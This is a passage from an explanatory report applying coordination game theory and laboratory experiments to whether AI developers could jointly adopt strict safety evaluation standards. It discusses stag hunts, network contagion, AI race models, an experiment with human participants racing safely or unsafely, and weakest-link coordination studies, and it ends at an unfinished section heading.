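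That symmetry also reverses the effect of each network feature. For thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6, more ties helped the payoff-dominant choice. Other things equal, a network with every possible tie ended about ten percentage points higher than one with half of them. Below 0.5, more ties hurt it, which agrees with the case of the six developers, where strictness spread more easily on the ring than in the full group. Advice to connect the developers more closely could therefore be right or wrong depending on their threshold, which nobody has measured.

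Centralization, where a few players have far more ties than the rest, also helped at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6. A star of six developers, in which five are tied only to the sixth at the centre, shows why it might. If the central developer turns strict and stays strict for one round at a payoff of 0, the others follow, even at a threshold of 0.75, because the only developer they are tied to is strict. The central developer then has good reason to stay strict. But a star is just as easy to turn lax, because the others would also follow the central developer if it turned lax.

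Researchers disagree about whether splitting a network into tight groups helps players reach efficient outcomes. Tomassini and Pestelacci simulated networks of about 1,000 players, including a real network of research coauthors, and found that communities promote efficient outcomes. Buskens and Snijders found that segmentation hurt for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6 but helped between 0.6 and two-thirds. They attribute this to group boundaries, which block the better choice when it is spreading and protect it when it is losing. This may explain much of the disagreement, since Tomassini and Pestelacci covered a wide range of payoffs and compared types of network that differ in several ways at once.

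### Copying the most successful

All these results assume that players work out their best response to what their neighbours are doing. Weidenholzer also surveys models in which players instead copy whoever earned the most, and in these they often settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

In the simplest case, players have no fixed ties. They meet in random pairs, and everyone can see the results. As soon as two strict players meet, they earn 18, the highest payoff in the table, and the others copy them. Even without a penalty on laxness, two players experimenting with strictness can convert a population of a hundred this way, whereas it would take 76 if players chose their best responses instead of copying.

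On a network, the outcome depends on how far along it players can see others' payoffs. Suppose three adjacent developers on the ring of six are strict and there is no penalty. The middle one has two strict neighbours and earns 18, while the other two strict developers earn 9. The lax developers next to them earn 13, and the remaining lax one earns 12. If developers see only their immediate neighbours, the strict ones at the edges copy the middle one and stay strict. The lax ones see no strict developer earning more than they do, so they stay lax. If developers can see two steps away, the two lax ones beside the strict group see the middle developer earning 18 and become strict, and the last lax one then does the same.

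Weidenholzer reports a general version of this result. When players can observe others beyond those whose choices affect their own payoffs, the payoff-dominant choice can spread from a small cluster, and in a large enough population it wins in the long run. The weakness is the assumption that developers copy each other. A lax developer that imitates the middle one drops from 13 to 9 in the next round, because its own neighbours differ from the middle one's. A company that understood its own position would not do this unless it expected the others to follow. Copying seems more plausible for test methods and report formats, where a developer may be unsure what works, than for the decision to delay a profitable release.

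### Choosing one's ties

Players may also be able to drop a partner instead of changing their own behaviour. In a model by Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo, which Weidenholzer presents in modified form, players add up their payoffs instead of averaging them, and lose some payoff for each tie they form. If that loss is small, everybody connects to everybody and players settle on the risk-dominant choice. If it is large, they settle on the payoff-dominant choice.

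With the first table's payoffs, strict developers start to do better than lax ones when the cost per tie rises above 8. Suppose half the industry is strict. A lax developer keeps ties to everyone and averages 13 minus the cost on each potential partner. A strict developer keeps ties only to the strict half and earns 18 minus the cost on each, so its average across all potential partners is half that amount. At a cost of 8, both averages are 5. Above 8, strict developers do better because they avoid the cost of ties that would earn them nothing. Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts obtained a less hopeful result in a model where both sides pay for a tie and players choose partners and behaviour separately. In that model, either equilibrium can last when ties are expensive.

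How quickly ties change also matters. Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, simulated a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.75. Players began by visiting one another at random and returned more often to partners with whom they had done well. Occasionally, a player switched to whichever type of hunting had done best in the previous round. When the chance of a switch was 10% per round, 22% of runs ended with everyone hunting stag. At 1%, players had time to find like-minded partners before switching, and 71% of runs ended that way. But if players started with strong habits about whom to visit, fewer than 1% of runs did so at either rate.

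A strict AI developer can refuse to share research with a lax one or end a joint project, but it can stop competing with the lax developer only by leaving the market. Competition is the tie through which the strict developer loses its customers in the payoff table. These models are therefore a better guide to alliances among developers than to the contest over release dates.

### Three kinds of tie

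In almost all of these models, a tie means that one player's payoff depends on another's choice, and the theorems on contagion are about these payoff ties. Developers can also have information ties, which carry knowledge or norms between them, and stakes, which give one party a share in another's profits. A diagram of who hires from whom, or who invests in whom, therefore does not show the network in Morris's theorem. Morris also assumes that payoff ties are mutual, while staff and money often flow mainly one way.

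The payoff ties among AI developers probably come mostly from competition, but also from the risk that one company's disaster brings regulation on all of them. Since the large developers sell similar products to similar customers, this network is likely to be close to fully connected, even if few of them are partners. In such a network, two strict developers could not count on converting the rest the way they did on the ring. A partnership can also add a payoff tie, for example if one company builds its product on another's model and suffers when that model fails.

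Staff movement creates mostly information ties. In *Network characteristics enabling efficient coordination* (2015), ties only carry information. Players face random opponents, then compare results with their social contacts and copy the most successful one. Networks with a few highly connected members reached the efficient outcome more often than "small-world" networks, which combine tight local groups with a few long-distance ties.

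If developers choose their best response, information alone doesn't change the 0.75 threshold, but it can change what they expect their rivals to do. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will be strict stays lax. If recruits from the rival persuade it that the rival's testing is serious, it may become 80% sure and switch to being strict. If they instead report that the rival cuts corners near deadlines, it would stay lax. The rival also needs some assurance, so staff moving in only one direction may not be enough.

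Staff can affect payoffs too. Recruits who know how to run a difficult test raise the payoff from strictness by making the test easier to run, and employees who would resign over a careless release lower the payoff from laxness. In the first table, the threshold falls to (12 − p)/16 if anything adds p to the payoff from strictness, or subtracts p from the payoff from laxness, whatever the rival does. If the recruits think the tests are a waste of time, p is negative and the threshold rises.

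Funding mainly creates stakes. Suppose each of two developers counts a fraction s of the other's profit as its own. Both being strict is then worth 18 + 18s to each, being lax against a strict rival is worth 14, both being lax is worth 12 + 12s, and being strict against a lax rival is worth 14s. The threshold becomes

q* = (12 − 2s) / (16 + 16s).

A 10% stake lowers a developer's threshold from 0.75 to 0.67, a 25% stake lowers it to 0.575, and a 40% stake lowers it to 0.5. If only one developer holds a stake, only that developer's threshold falls. These figures apply only if the developer lets the stake influence its release decisions, and a small or passive shareholding may not influence them.

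An investor with equal shares in both developers would compare their combined profits, which are 36 if both are strict, 24 if both are lax and 14 if they differ. It would prefer both to be strict, but if it could influence only one, it would want that developer to match the other. An investor with shares in only one developer has no such reason to care about the rival. If it also loses money from every delay, its pressure acts like a cost on strictness. A cost of 2 would raise the threshold to 0.875, and with a cost above 4 the developer would do better by being lax whatever its rival did.

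## The AI race in models and in one experiment

The stag hunt in the first payoff table would become a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for being lax against a strict rival were, say, 20 instead of 14. The adoption threshold would then disappear, because a developer would do better to be lax even if it were certain that its rival would be strict. Most of the theory so far therefore applies to AI developers only if they are in a coordination game.

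Researchers classify the situation among AI developers as different games, partly because they have different decisions in mind. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios framed as games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination problem. One such problem is the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to match but each prefers a different option. A shared evaluation standard involves all of these games, because developers race to release, decide whether rigorous testing is worth the delay, and would presumably each like the common tests to resemble their own.

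Even the claim that the race itself is a prisoner's dilemma is disputable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) is against a player's own interest. It gives three reasons: racing increases several risks, the prize may be smaller than it looks, and opponents become more likely to race too. The third reason applies only if opponents can observe a player's choice and respond, which a table of simultaneous choices leaves out.

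### From one game to the other

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing from OpenAI, asked what would make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They describe a race to the bottom in which one company cuts its safety work to get ahead, the others do the same to catch up, and they all end up about where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. They say this race has a single equilibrium, as a prisoner's dilemma does. But their definition of a collective action problem requires only that each company prefers to cut corners given what it expects the others to do, which is also true of two developers stuck at the lax equilibrium of a stag hunt.

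They identify five factors that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a number in the stag hunt of the first table.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the rival will be strict | q rises |
| Shared upside | More to gain if both are strict | 18 rises |
| Low exposure | Less to lose by being strict alone | 0 rises |
| Low advantage | Less to gain by being lax alone | 14 falls |
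| Shared downside | More to lose if both are lax | 12 falls |

Any of the five factors can help in a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 20, only shared upside and low advantage can make joint strictness stable, because a developer that is sure its rival will be strict compares only the 18 it would get for being strict with the 20 it would get for being lax. More trust would not change that comparison. A penalty of just over 2 for being lax would turn the game into a stag hunt, where trust would matter.

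OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, takes examples from other products. A company that ignores the USB standard gains little, because its connectors won't fit most devices. Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a competitor that kept using it would have done them little harm. AI developers don't have the same built-in reason to follow evaluation standards, since a model that skipped biology tests works just as well in a customer's software. A law that made testing a condition of sale would be closer to the solder rule.

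Askell and colleagues also point out that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because a company that lapses today can expect its rivals to retaliate. Suppose the two developers with the payoff of 20 expect five releases on average, with an 80% chance after each that there will be another. Each is either always lax, or strict until its rival lapses and lax from then on. Over all the releases, the developer choosing the row earns:

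| | The other is strict until a lapse | The other is always lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict until a lapse** | 90 | 48 |
| **Always lax** | 68 | 60 |

Repeated releases form a stag hunt with a threshold of about 0.35, although each release alone is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation works only if developers can detect a lapse before the next release and the next release still matters. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a game played once.

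Askell and colleagues are deliberately pessimistic in assuming at least a moderate advantage in being first. They acknowledge that there may be none, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about the market. Pharmaceutical companies also gain from speed, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of failures.

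### A race with a prize at the end

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a model of the race that shows when each game arises. Developers compete in pairs to complete a fixed number of steps. A safe developer pays a small cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. A developer that was unsafe throughout then loses everything with probability r, and one that was unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

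When the finish is near, the prize is worth far more than any income along the way. In the main example, the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe winner, while the whole market yields 4 per round. With s = 1.5 and the market income left out, two safe developers earn 50 each per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 150(1 − r), because it gets the whole prize in two-thirds of the time a safe winner would need. The safe developer gets nothing. Two unsafe developers earn 75(1 − r) each.

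Both developers do better by being safe than by both being unsafe when the risk r is above 0.33, because 50 then exceeds 75(1 − r). But safety is risk-dominant only when r is above about 0.78, where 50 + 0 exceeds 150(1 − r) + 75(1 − r). For a speed of s, these thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues calculated the long-run behavior of a population of 100 players who tended to copy whoever did better and occasionally tried something else. When the probability that unsafe development ends in disaster is below 0.33, which they call the innovation zone, the players are better off developing unsafely, and they do. When it is above 0.78, the compliance zone, they are better off developing safely, and they do that too. In the dilemma zone between these values, they would all be better off developing safely but mostly end up developing unsafely.

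The payoffs divide the dilemma zone into two parts, though the paper treats it as a single region. Joint safety is an equilibrium only if 50 exceeds 150(1 − r), where r is the risk, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma for risks between 0.33 and 0.67 and a stag hunt above that.

| Risk r | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 75 | 37.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
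| 0.7 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 | Stag hunt, threshold 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 15 | Stag hunt, threshold 0.43 |

A developer is therefore in a coordination game only if it believes that being unsafe carries a two-in-three chance of losing everything. Hardly any company can believe that skipping an evaluation is that risky, so the model, taken literally, puts AI developers in a prisoner's dilemma or in the innovation zone.

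The innovation zone is not reassuring, because the model measures welfare by the players' average payoff and so counts harm to the public only to the extent that it lowers that payoff. A version in which the racers share the setback has the same limits when the finish is near.

More competitors make safety harder to sustain. The dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer that beats everyone else. If eight safe developers split the prize equally but a lone unsafe one takes all of it, joint safety is stable only when the risk is above about 0.92.

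The distance to the prize matters as much as the risk. When the prize is very far away, steady income outweighs it and safe development usually prevails, sometimes even where the players would earn more by taking risks. So whether developers face a dilemma depends partly on how close they think a decisive lead is.

### Adding a pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds something closer to a standard that players can join. Before a race, each player can offer to commit to safe development, and the commitment holds only if both agree. The other player or an outside institution can punish a player who breaks the commitment. The punishment slows the offender, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main examples. Players who never committed can take risks without punishment.

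In short races, this arrangement led to the better outcome for the players in all three zones. In the dilemma zone, it also produced more safety than punishment without pledges did. Players who are willing to commit act safely with each other and unsafely with anyone who refuses, so those who refuse can't exploit them.

This is encouraging for a standards body, but it requires visible violations and heavy penalties, much as the conditional pledges Avramopoulos proposed do. The players can also treat each rival differently, but a developer that releases one model to everybody can't be strict towards the rivals that signed and lax towards the rest.

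### Unequal developers

In these models, every player is equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same race on networks, where players compete with their neighbours and copy the successful ones. Unsafe development was about as common on square grids as in a fully mixed population, but much less common on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many ties and most players have few. The dilemma zone for short races shrank but did not disappear.

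The improvement depends on how the model counts success. Players add up their payoffs, so a hub with fifty ties can profit from fifty races, and its neighbours then copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's total by its number of ties, the improvement almost vanished. Dividing seems more realistic for frontier developers, because a company that releases a general-purpose model competes with all its rivals in much the same market and doesn't win a separate prize from each. Adding up would suit a company that competes in many separate markets.

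They also made some players permanently safe, starting with the hubs, the players with the most ties. In short races, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe development. In long races, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where the players would have earned more by taking risks. This is only weak support for persuading the most influential developer first, because the result relies on players copying successful neighbours, and an industry of a dozen companies is too small to have hubs of this kind.

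### The experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a preprint, had real people run such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them anonymously, and asked each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, and the player choosing the row earned:

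| | The other plays Safe | The other plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, someone who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance. The players could see each other's moves, earnings, risk and position.

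Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards.

The experiment supported neither of its two preregistered hypotheses. The researchers expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose it 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. The researchers also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but found no significant relationship.

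The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing the earlier results. Players in this condition chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The differences from the other two conditions were just statistically significant in simple comparisons that treated the two members of a pair as independent, but not in regressions that accounted for pairing. The groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% condition, 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition, although nationality did not significantly predict Unsafe play.

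### Which game the participants were playing

The lack of any difference between 60% and 90% is surprising in view of the payoffs for the whole race. If players can only be Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout, the expected totals are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Threshold for Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | None: Unsafe always pays more |
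| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.03 |

With only these two strategies, all-Safe and all-Unsafe are both equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 51.5% and 92.1%, so the 60% and 90% conditions were coordination games. At 60%, Safe is the better choice only for a player who is more than 68% sure that the other will be Safe, while at 90%, being 3% sure is enough. Yet players chose Unsafe equally often in both conditions.

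Players could change their choice every round. Someone who plays Unsafe once and then copies the other player's last move will finish half a step ahead of an opponent who always plays Safe, and will take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one move carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Fernández Domingos and Han found that Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once such strategies are available. A shared evaluation standard would be similarly fragile if skipping one test just before a launch could decide who won the market.

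Allowing for these strategies still doesn't explain the result. The equilibrium strategies start with Unsafe at 10% and 60%, but at 90% the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so Unsafe play should have fallen sharply. Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the data, which reproduces the general pattern. But in the version that fits best, payoffs have only a slight influence on which strategies spread, so the fit is weak evidence that players were responding to the incentives in the table.

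### What the players responded to

After their hypotheses failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The best predictor of Unsafe play was the other player's previous move. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the other player had just done so. In a model with interactions, the ratio is about 1.8 for players whose own last move was Safe and 2.7 for those whose last move was Unsafe, though the difference is only marginally significant. Players whose first move was Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

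In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the corresponding ratio is about 1.3 rather than 1.8, with a p-value of 0.057. Part of the effect may be that some pairs played Unsafe more than others throughout. People probably do respond to corner-cutting by cutting corners themselves in this game, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The evidence that falling behind drives Unsafe play is weaker than the title suggests. In the regressions without interactions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Adding up the coefficients of the fullest model shows that the effect of a lead depended on the previous moves:

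| Player's last move | Other player's last move | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 26% lower |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Unsafe | Safe | 19% higher |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 23% higher |

Being ahead was associated with safer play only among players who had just played Safe. Players who had just played Unsafe were more likely to play Unsafe again if they were ahead. This dependence on a player's own last move is statistically significant (p = 0.011). The 26% figure is only barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the model leaves out the first-round choice.

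A lead is also a consequence of earlier choices, because a player who is one step ahead has chosen Unsafe two more times than the other. Being ahead therefore partly reflects an existing preference for Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations don't establish causation.

Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Each race had only two players, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster at one AI company could bring regulation on all of them. Losing the race also protected a player from setbacks. The players had no common standard to join, so the results provide little evidence about whether they would have joined one or kept to it.

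*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reran the race with language models as the players and extended it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than the human participants did, so they are a poor substitute for people in this game.

Simulation games offer players a wider range of decisions than a choice between Safe and Unsafe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on structured interviews with the three senior facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018. Facilitators can notice bargaining and changes of plan that a binary choice would never reveal. But one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may influence how people play it and what facilitators remember. Such recollections are more useful for deciding what to test next than for estimating how often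 real developers would cooperate.

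## Experiments on group coordination

Economists have also run experiments with simpler games than the AI race. In these games, paid volunteers earn the most if they all choose a demanding option, but they lose money if they choose it and others don't.

### Large groups and pairs

The best-known of these experiments is the weakest-link game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, then learned the lowest choice in the group. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose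 1 earned $0.10.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011) report in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* that the lowest choice never exceeded 4 in any of the seven groups. After the third round, it was 1 in every group. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that 72% of the students had dropped to the lowest effort within ten rounds.

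Some of the same students later played the same game in pairs. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached the highest effort, 7. When students changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. A player with a fixed partner can choose 7 at a loss for a round or two to persuade the partner to follow, but a player who changes partners gains little by doing so.

The payoffs also explain much of the difference between pairs and large groups. If the only choices were 1 and 7, choosing 7 would have the higher expected payoff when the chance that everyone else chose 7 was above 50%. A player in a pair would need to be more than 50% sure of one person, while a player in a group of fifteen whose members decide independently would need to be about 95% sure of each of the other fourteen.

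Later experiments used groups of intermediate size. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected their results for the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | Someone chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

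Groups of three players found it difficult to coordinate, and no group of six managed it. Di Girolamo (2015) also found that groups of three did better than groups of six over ten rounds. This evidence suggests that if the safety of the whole AI industry depended on its most careless member, a dozen developers would be too many to coordinate without help.

### How well the adoption threshold predicts play

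Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested whether the adoption threshold predicts what people do in two-player stag hunts. They pooled data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments in which players changed partners and could not communicate. By the eighth round, at least 96% of players chose the demanding option in the two games with a threshold of one third.

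Three of the games in the pooled data had a threshold of 0.75, the same threshold two developers face when there is no penalty on laxness. In the eighth round of these games, 0%, 20% and 56% of players chose the demanding option. People therefore don't always fail to coordinate at that threshold, but most chose the safe option in two of the three games.

Dal Bó and colleagues then ran an experiment of their own, in which 70 people played sixteen stag hunts side by side for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each round. Two players who both chose the demanding option earned 90 points each, and two who both chose the safe one earned 60. The other payoffs varied from game to game. Eight of the sixteen games show the pattern:

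| Adoption threshold | Chose the demanding option, round 1 | Chose the demanding option, round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.44 | 73% | 84% |
| 0.53 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

With experience, players usually moved towards the demanding option when the threshold was low and away from it when the threshold was high. In the game with a threshold of 0.44, which has nearly the same structure as the developers' game with a penalty of 5, 84% of players ended up choosing the demanding option.

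But the threshold predicts choices only roughly. Half the players still chose the demanding option at 0.80, probably because a player who chose it alone in that game lost only 20 points. At 0.43, one session ended with more than 90% choosing the demanding option and another with fewer than 20%, although the payoffs were identical. In a game with a threshold of 0.62, the share choosing the demanding option fell to 20% when people played sixteen games at once, but rose to a high level when other people played that game alone. Giving players more options within a single game did not reproduce the difference, so the number of options does not seem to explain it.

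Attitudes to risk don't explain the results either. In some sessions, Dal Bó and colleagues paid players in chances of winning a fixed prize, which was meant to make them indifferent to risk. By the last round, these players' choices did not differ significantly from those of players paid in the ordinary way.

### Raising rewards for a while

Van Huyck and colleagues temporarily made effort free for some of their large groups that had settled on low effort. Immediately, 84% of players chose 7, the highest level, and by the fifth round 96% did. When effort became costly again, choices fell, and within five rounds 84% of players were choosing 1, the lowest level.

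Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, got a better result with small groups. Players acted as workers in firms of four and chose among five levels of effort in a weakest-link game. Low rewards first led most firms into poor coordination. Raising the rewards improved it, but large increases worked no better than small ones. A working-paper version by Cooper and Brandts adds that cutting the reward had little effect once workers had reached a higher level of effort.

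Group size may explain why the improvement lasted in one experiment but not the other. Even if each of fifteen players has a 96% chance of choosing 7, all of them will do so only about 54% of the time. Many large groups may therefore have had little experience of success before effort became costly again. Four workers are more likely to see every colleague make the effort.

The firms' recovery suggests that even a penalty too small to rule out joint laxness, such as the 5 in the developers' game, could sometimes change what developers expect of each other. The workers all learned about the higher reward together, which may have given each a reason to expect the others to respond.

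### Messages and announcements

Nonbinding messages can help people coordinate. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit review an experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio in which an outsider told pairs which option to choose. When the outsider recommended the option that was best for both, 98% of pairs followed the advice. That option was also the least risky, which made the task easier. But in a later experiment where the best option was the riskier one, more than 90% of pairs still followed such a recommendation.

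Larger groups benefit less reliably from communication. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann had groups of nine play the weakest-link game for eight rounds, with the same payoffs as van Huyck and colleagues. Before each round, every player announced an intended effort, and everyone saw the distribution of announcements. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit infer from the players' earnings that everybody chose 7 in all eight rounds in only one of eight groups, though a group that slipped once and recovered would fail this test. The other seven groups coordinated to varying degrees, whereas both silent groups of nine in Weber's table had someone choosing 1 by round five.

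How players receive a message also matters. In one experiment, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave every player a sheet recommending the highest effort. In groups that stayed together, the recommendation solved the coordination problem only if an experimenter also read it aloud. Reading it aloud shows each player that the others have heard it, which gives them more reason to expect the others to act on it. In groups whose members changed every round, even a recommendation read aloud was not enough without a bonus for good performance.

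Frontier developers face the same competitors with each release, so they are more like the groups that stayed together. A public recommendation from a body they all respect might therefore help, and would probably work better than separate private assurances. In a second study of firms, Brandts and Cooper found that managers improved coordination more by talking to workers than by paying them bonuses. Those managers belonged to the firm, though, and a competitor's announcement may have less influence.

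### Growing a group slowly

Large groups have trouble coordinating, so Weber tried growing them from pairs, which coordinate easily. Two players began a weakest-link game, and others joined on a schedule everyone knew, almost always one at a time, until there were twelve. Each player earned $0.90 if everyone chose 7 and $0.30 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 lost $0.30.

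The lowest choice fell to 1 in all five groups that started with twelve players. Nine other groups grew from two to twelve players, and the newcomers watched the earlier results. When these groups first reached full size, the lowest choice was 7 in three of them, between 3 and 5 in three, and 1 in three. In three further groups, newcomers joined without knowing the earlier results, and the lowest choice had fallen to 1 in all three by the time they had eight members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each of these groups chose less than 7 on their first turn.

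The evidence that starting small and growing helps a group coordinate is only suggestive, because there were so few groups. When Weber treated each group as one observation, the difference between grown groups and those that started large was only marginally significant. Success could also fade. Three rounds after reaching full size, only two of the nine grown groups still had a lowest choice of 7.

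In another experiment, Weber let players acting as managers decide how fast to expand their groups. All four expanded too quickly at first. Two started again more slowly and built groups of twelve with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players choose to leave or merge groups instead of following the schedule. Larger groups could earn more. In most communities, large efficient groups eventually prevailed. They grew from small groups whose members kept their effort high and didn't overreact when effort occasionally dropped. Most of the initial doubters eventually joined them.

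These results give some support to starting an evaluation standard with a few committed developers and letting others join once they can see its record. But the players waiting to join Weber's groups could not harm anyone until they entered. Developers outside a standard are already releasing models, and if one of them causes a disaster, the developers inside it may suffer too.

### Choosing between platforms

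Some experiments look more like the adoption of a technical standard. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, compare them to buyers and sellers who must decide which of two islands to trade on. A market has two players of each type, all of whom choose a platform at the same time. Each player benefits from having the other type on the same platform but earns less when its own type is there too. In one version, a player's earnings after fees are:

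| | The other three use the better platform | The other three use the worse platform |
|---|---|---|
| **Better platform** | 9 | 1 |
| **Worse platform** | 1 | 7 |

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran this experiment in 2009 and found that markets moved almost completely to the better platform, even after players had spent several rounds with access only to the worse one. Heggedal and Helland repeated it in Norway with 48 students, who played three sets of fifteen rounds. The students had to use one particular platform for the first five rounds of each set and could choose between platforms after that. In the free rounds of the last set, they chose the better platform 97% of the time, and all four players in a market chose it 88% of the time.

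Heggedal and Helland then raised a single payoff for another 60 students. In the version above, a player who was alone of its type on the worse platform, with both players of the other type, now earned 19 instead of 8. Nobody earns this amount in any stable outcome in which players stick to one platform, so in standard theory the change should not make the better platform less attractive. But in the last set, students chose the better platform only 36% of the time, and all four were on it 6% of the time.

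The higher payoff makes the worse platform more attractive when nobody knows what the others will do. Against three players who choose at random, the better platform's average payoff advantage falls from 1.5 to about 0.1. Players also tended to repeat choices that had paid them well before, which is the explanation Heggedal and Helland favour. Players in the failed markets kept switching instead of settling on the worse platform. They changed platform in 27% of rounds, compared with 4% in the successful markets.

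Heggedal and Helland also found, unlike Hossain and Morgan, that the starting point mattered. Players who started on the worse platform were about 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one later, although the evidence was weaker with the original payoffs.

The main experiments compare as follows:

| Study | Group size | What the researchers varied | Share reaching the efficient outcome |
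|---|---|---|---|
| van Huyck and colleagues | 14–16 | Large group | 0 of 7 groups |
| van Huyck and colleagues | 2 | Fixed partner | 12 of 14 pairs |
| Dal Bó and colleagues | 2 | Payoffs of sixteen stag hunts, with changing partners | 9% to 97% of choices in the last round |
| Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio | 2 | Recommendation from an outsider | 98% of pairs |
| Blume and Ortmann | 9 | Announcements by every player | 1 of 8 groups in every round |
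| Weber | 12 | Full size from the start | 0 of 5 groups |
| Weber | 2 growing to 12 | Newcomers knew the group's history | 3 of 9 groups on reaching full size |
| Weber | 2 growing to 12 | Newcomers did not know the history | 0 of 3 groups |
| Heggedal and Helland | 4 | Original platform payoffs | 88% of market rounds in the last set |
| Heggedal and Helland | 4 | Higher payoff for a lone player on the worse platform | 6% of market rounds in the last set |

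### Why people choose good platforms but fail in weakest-link games

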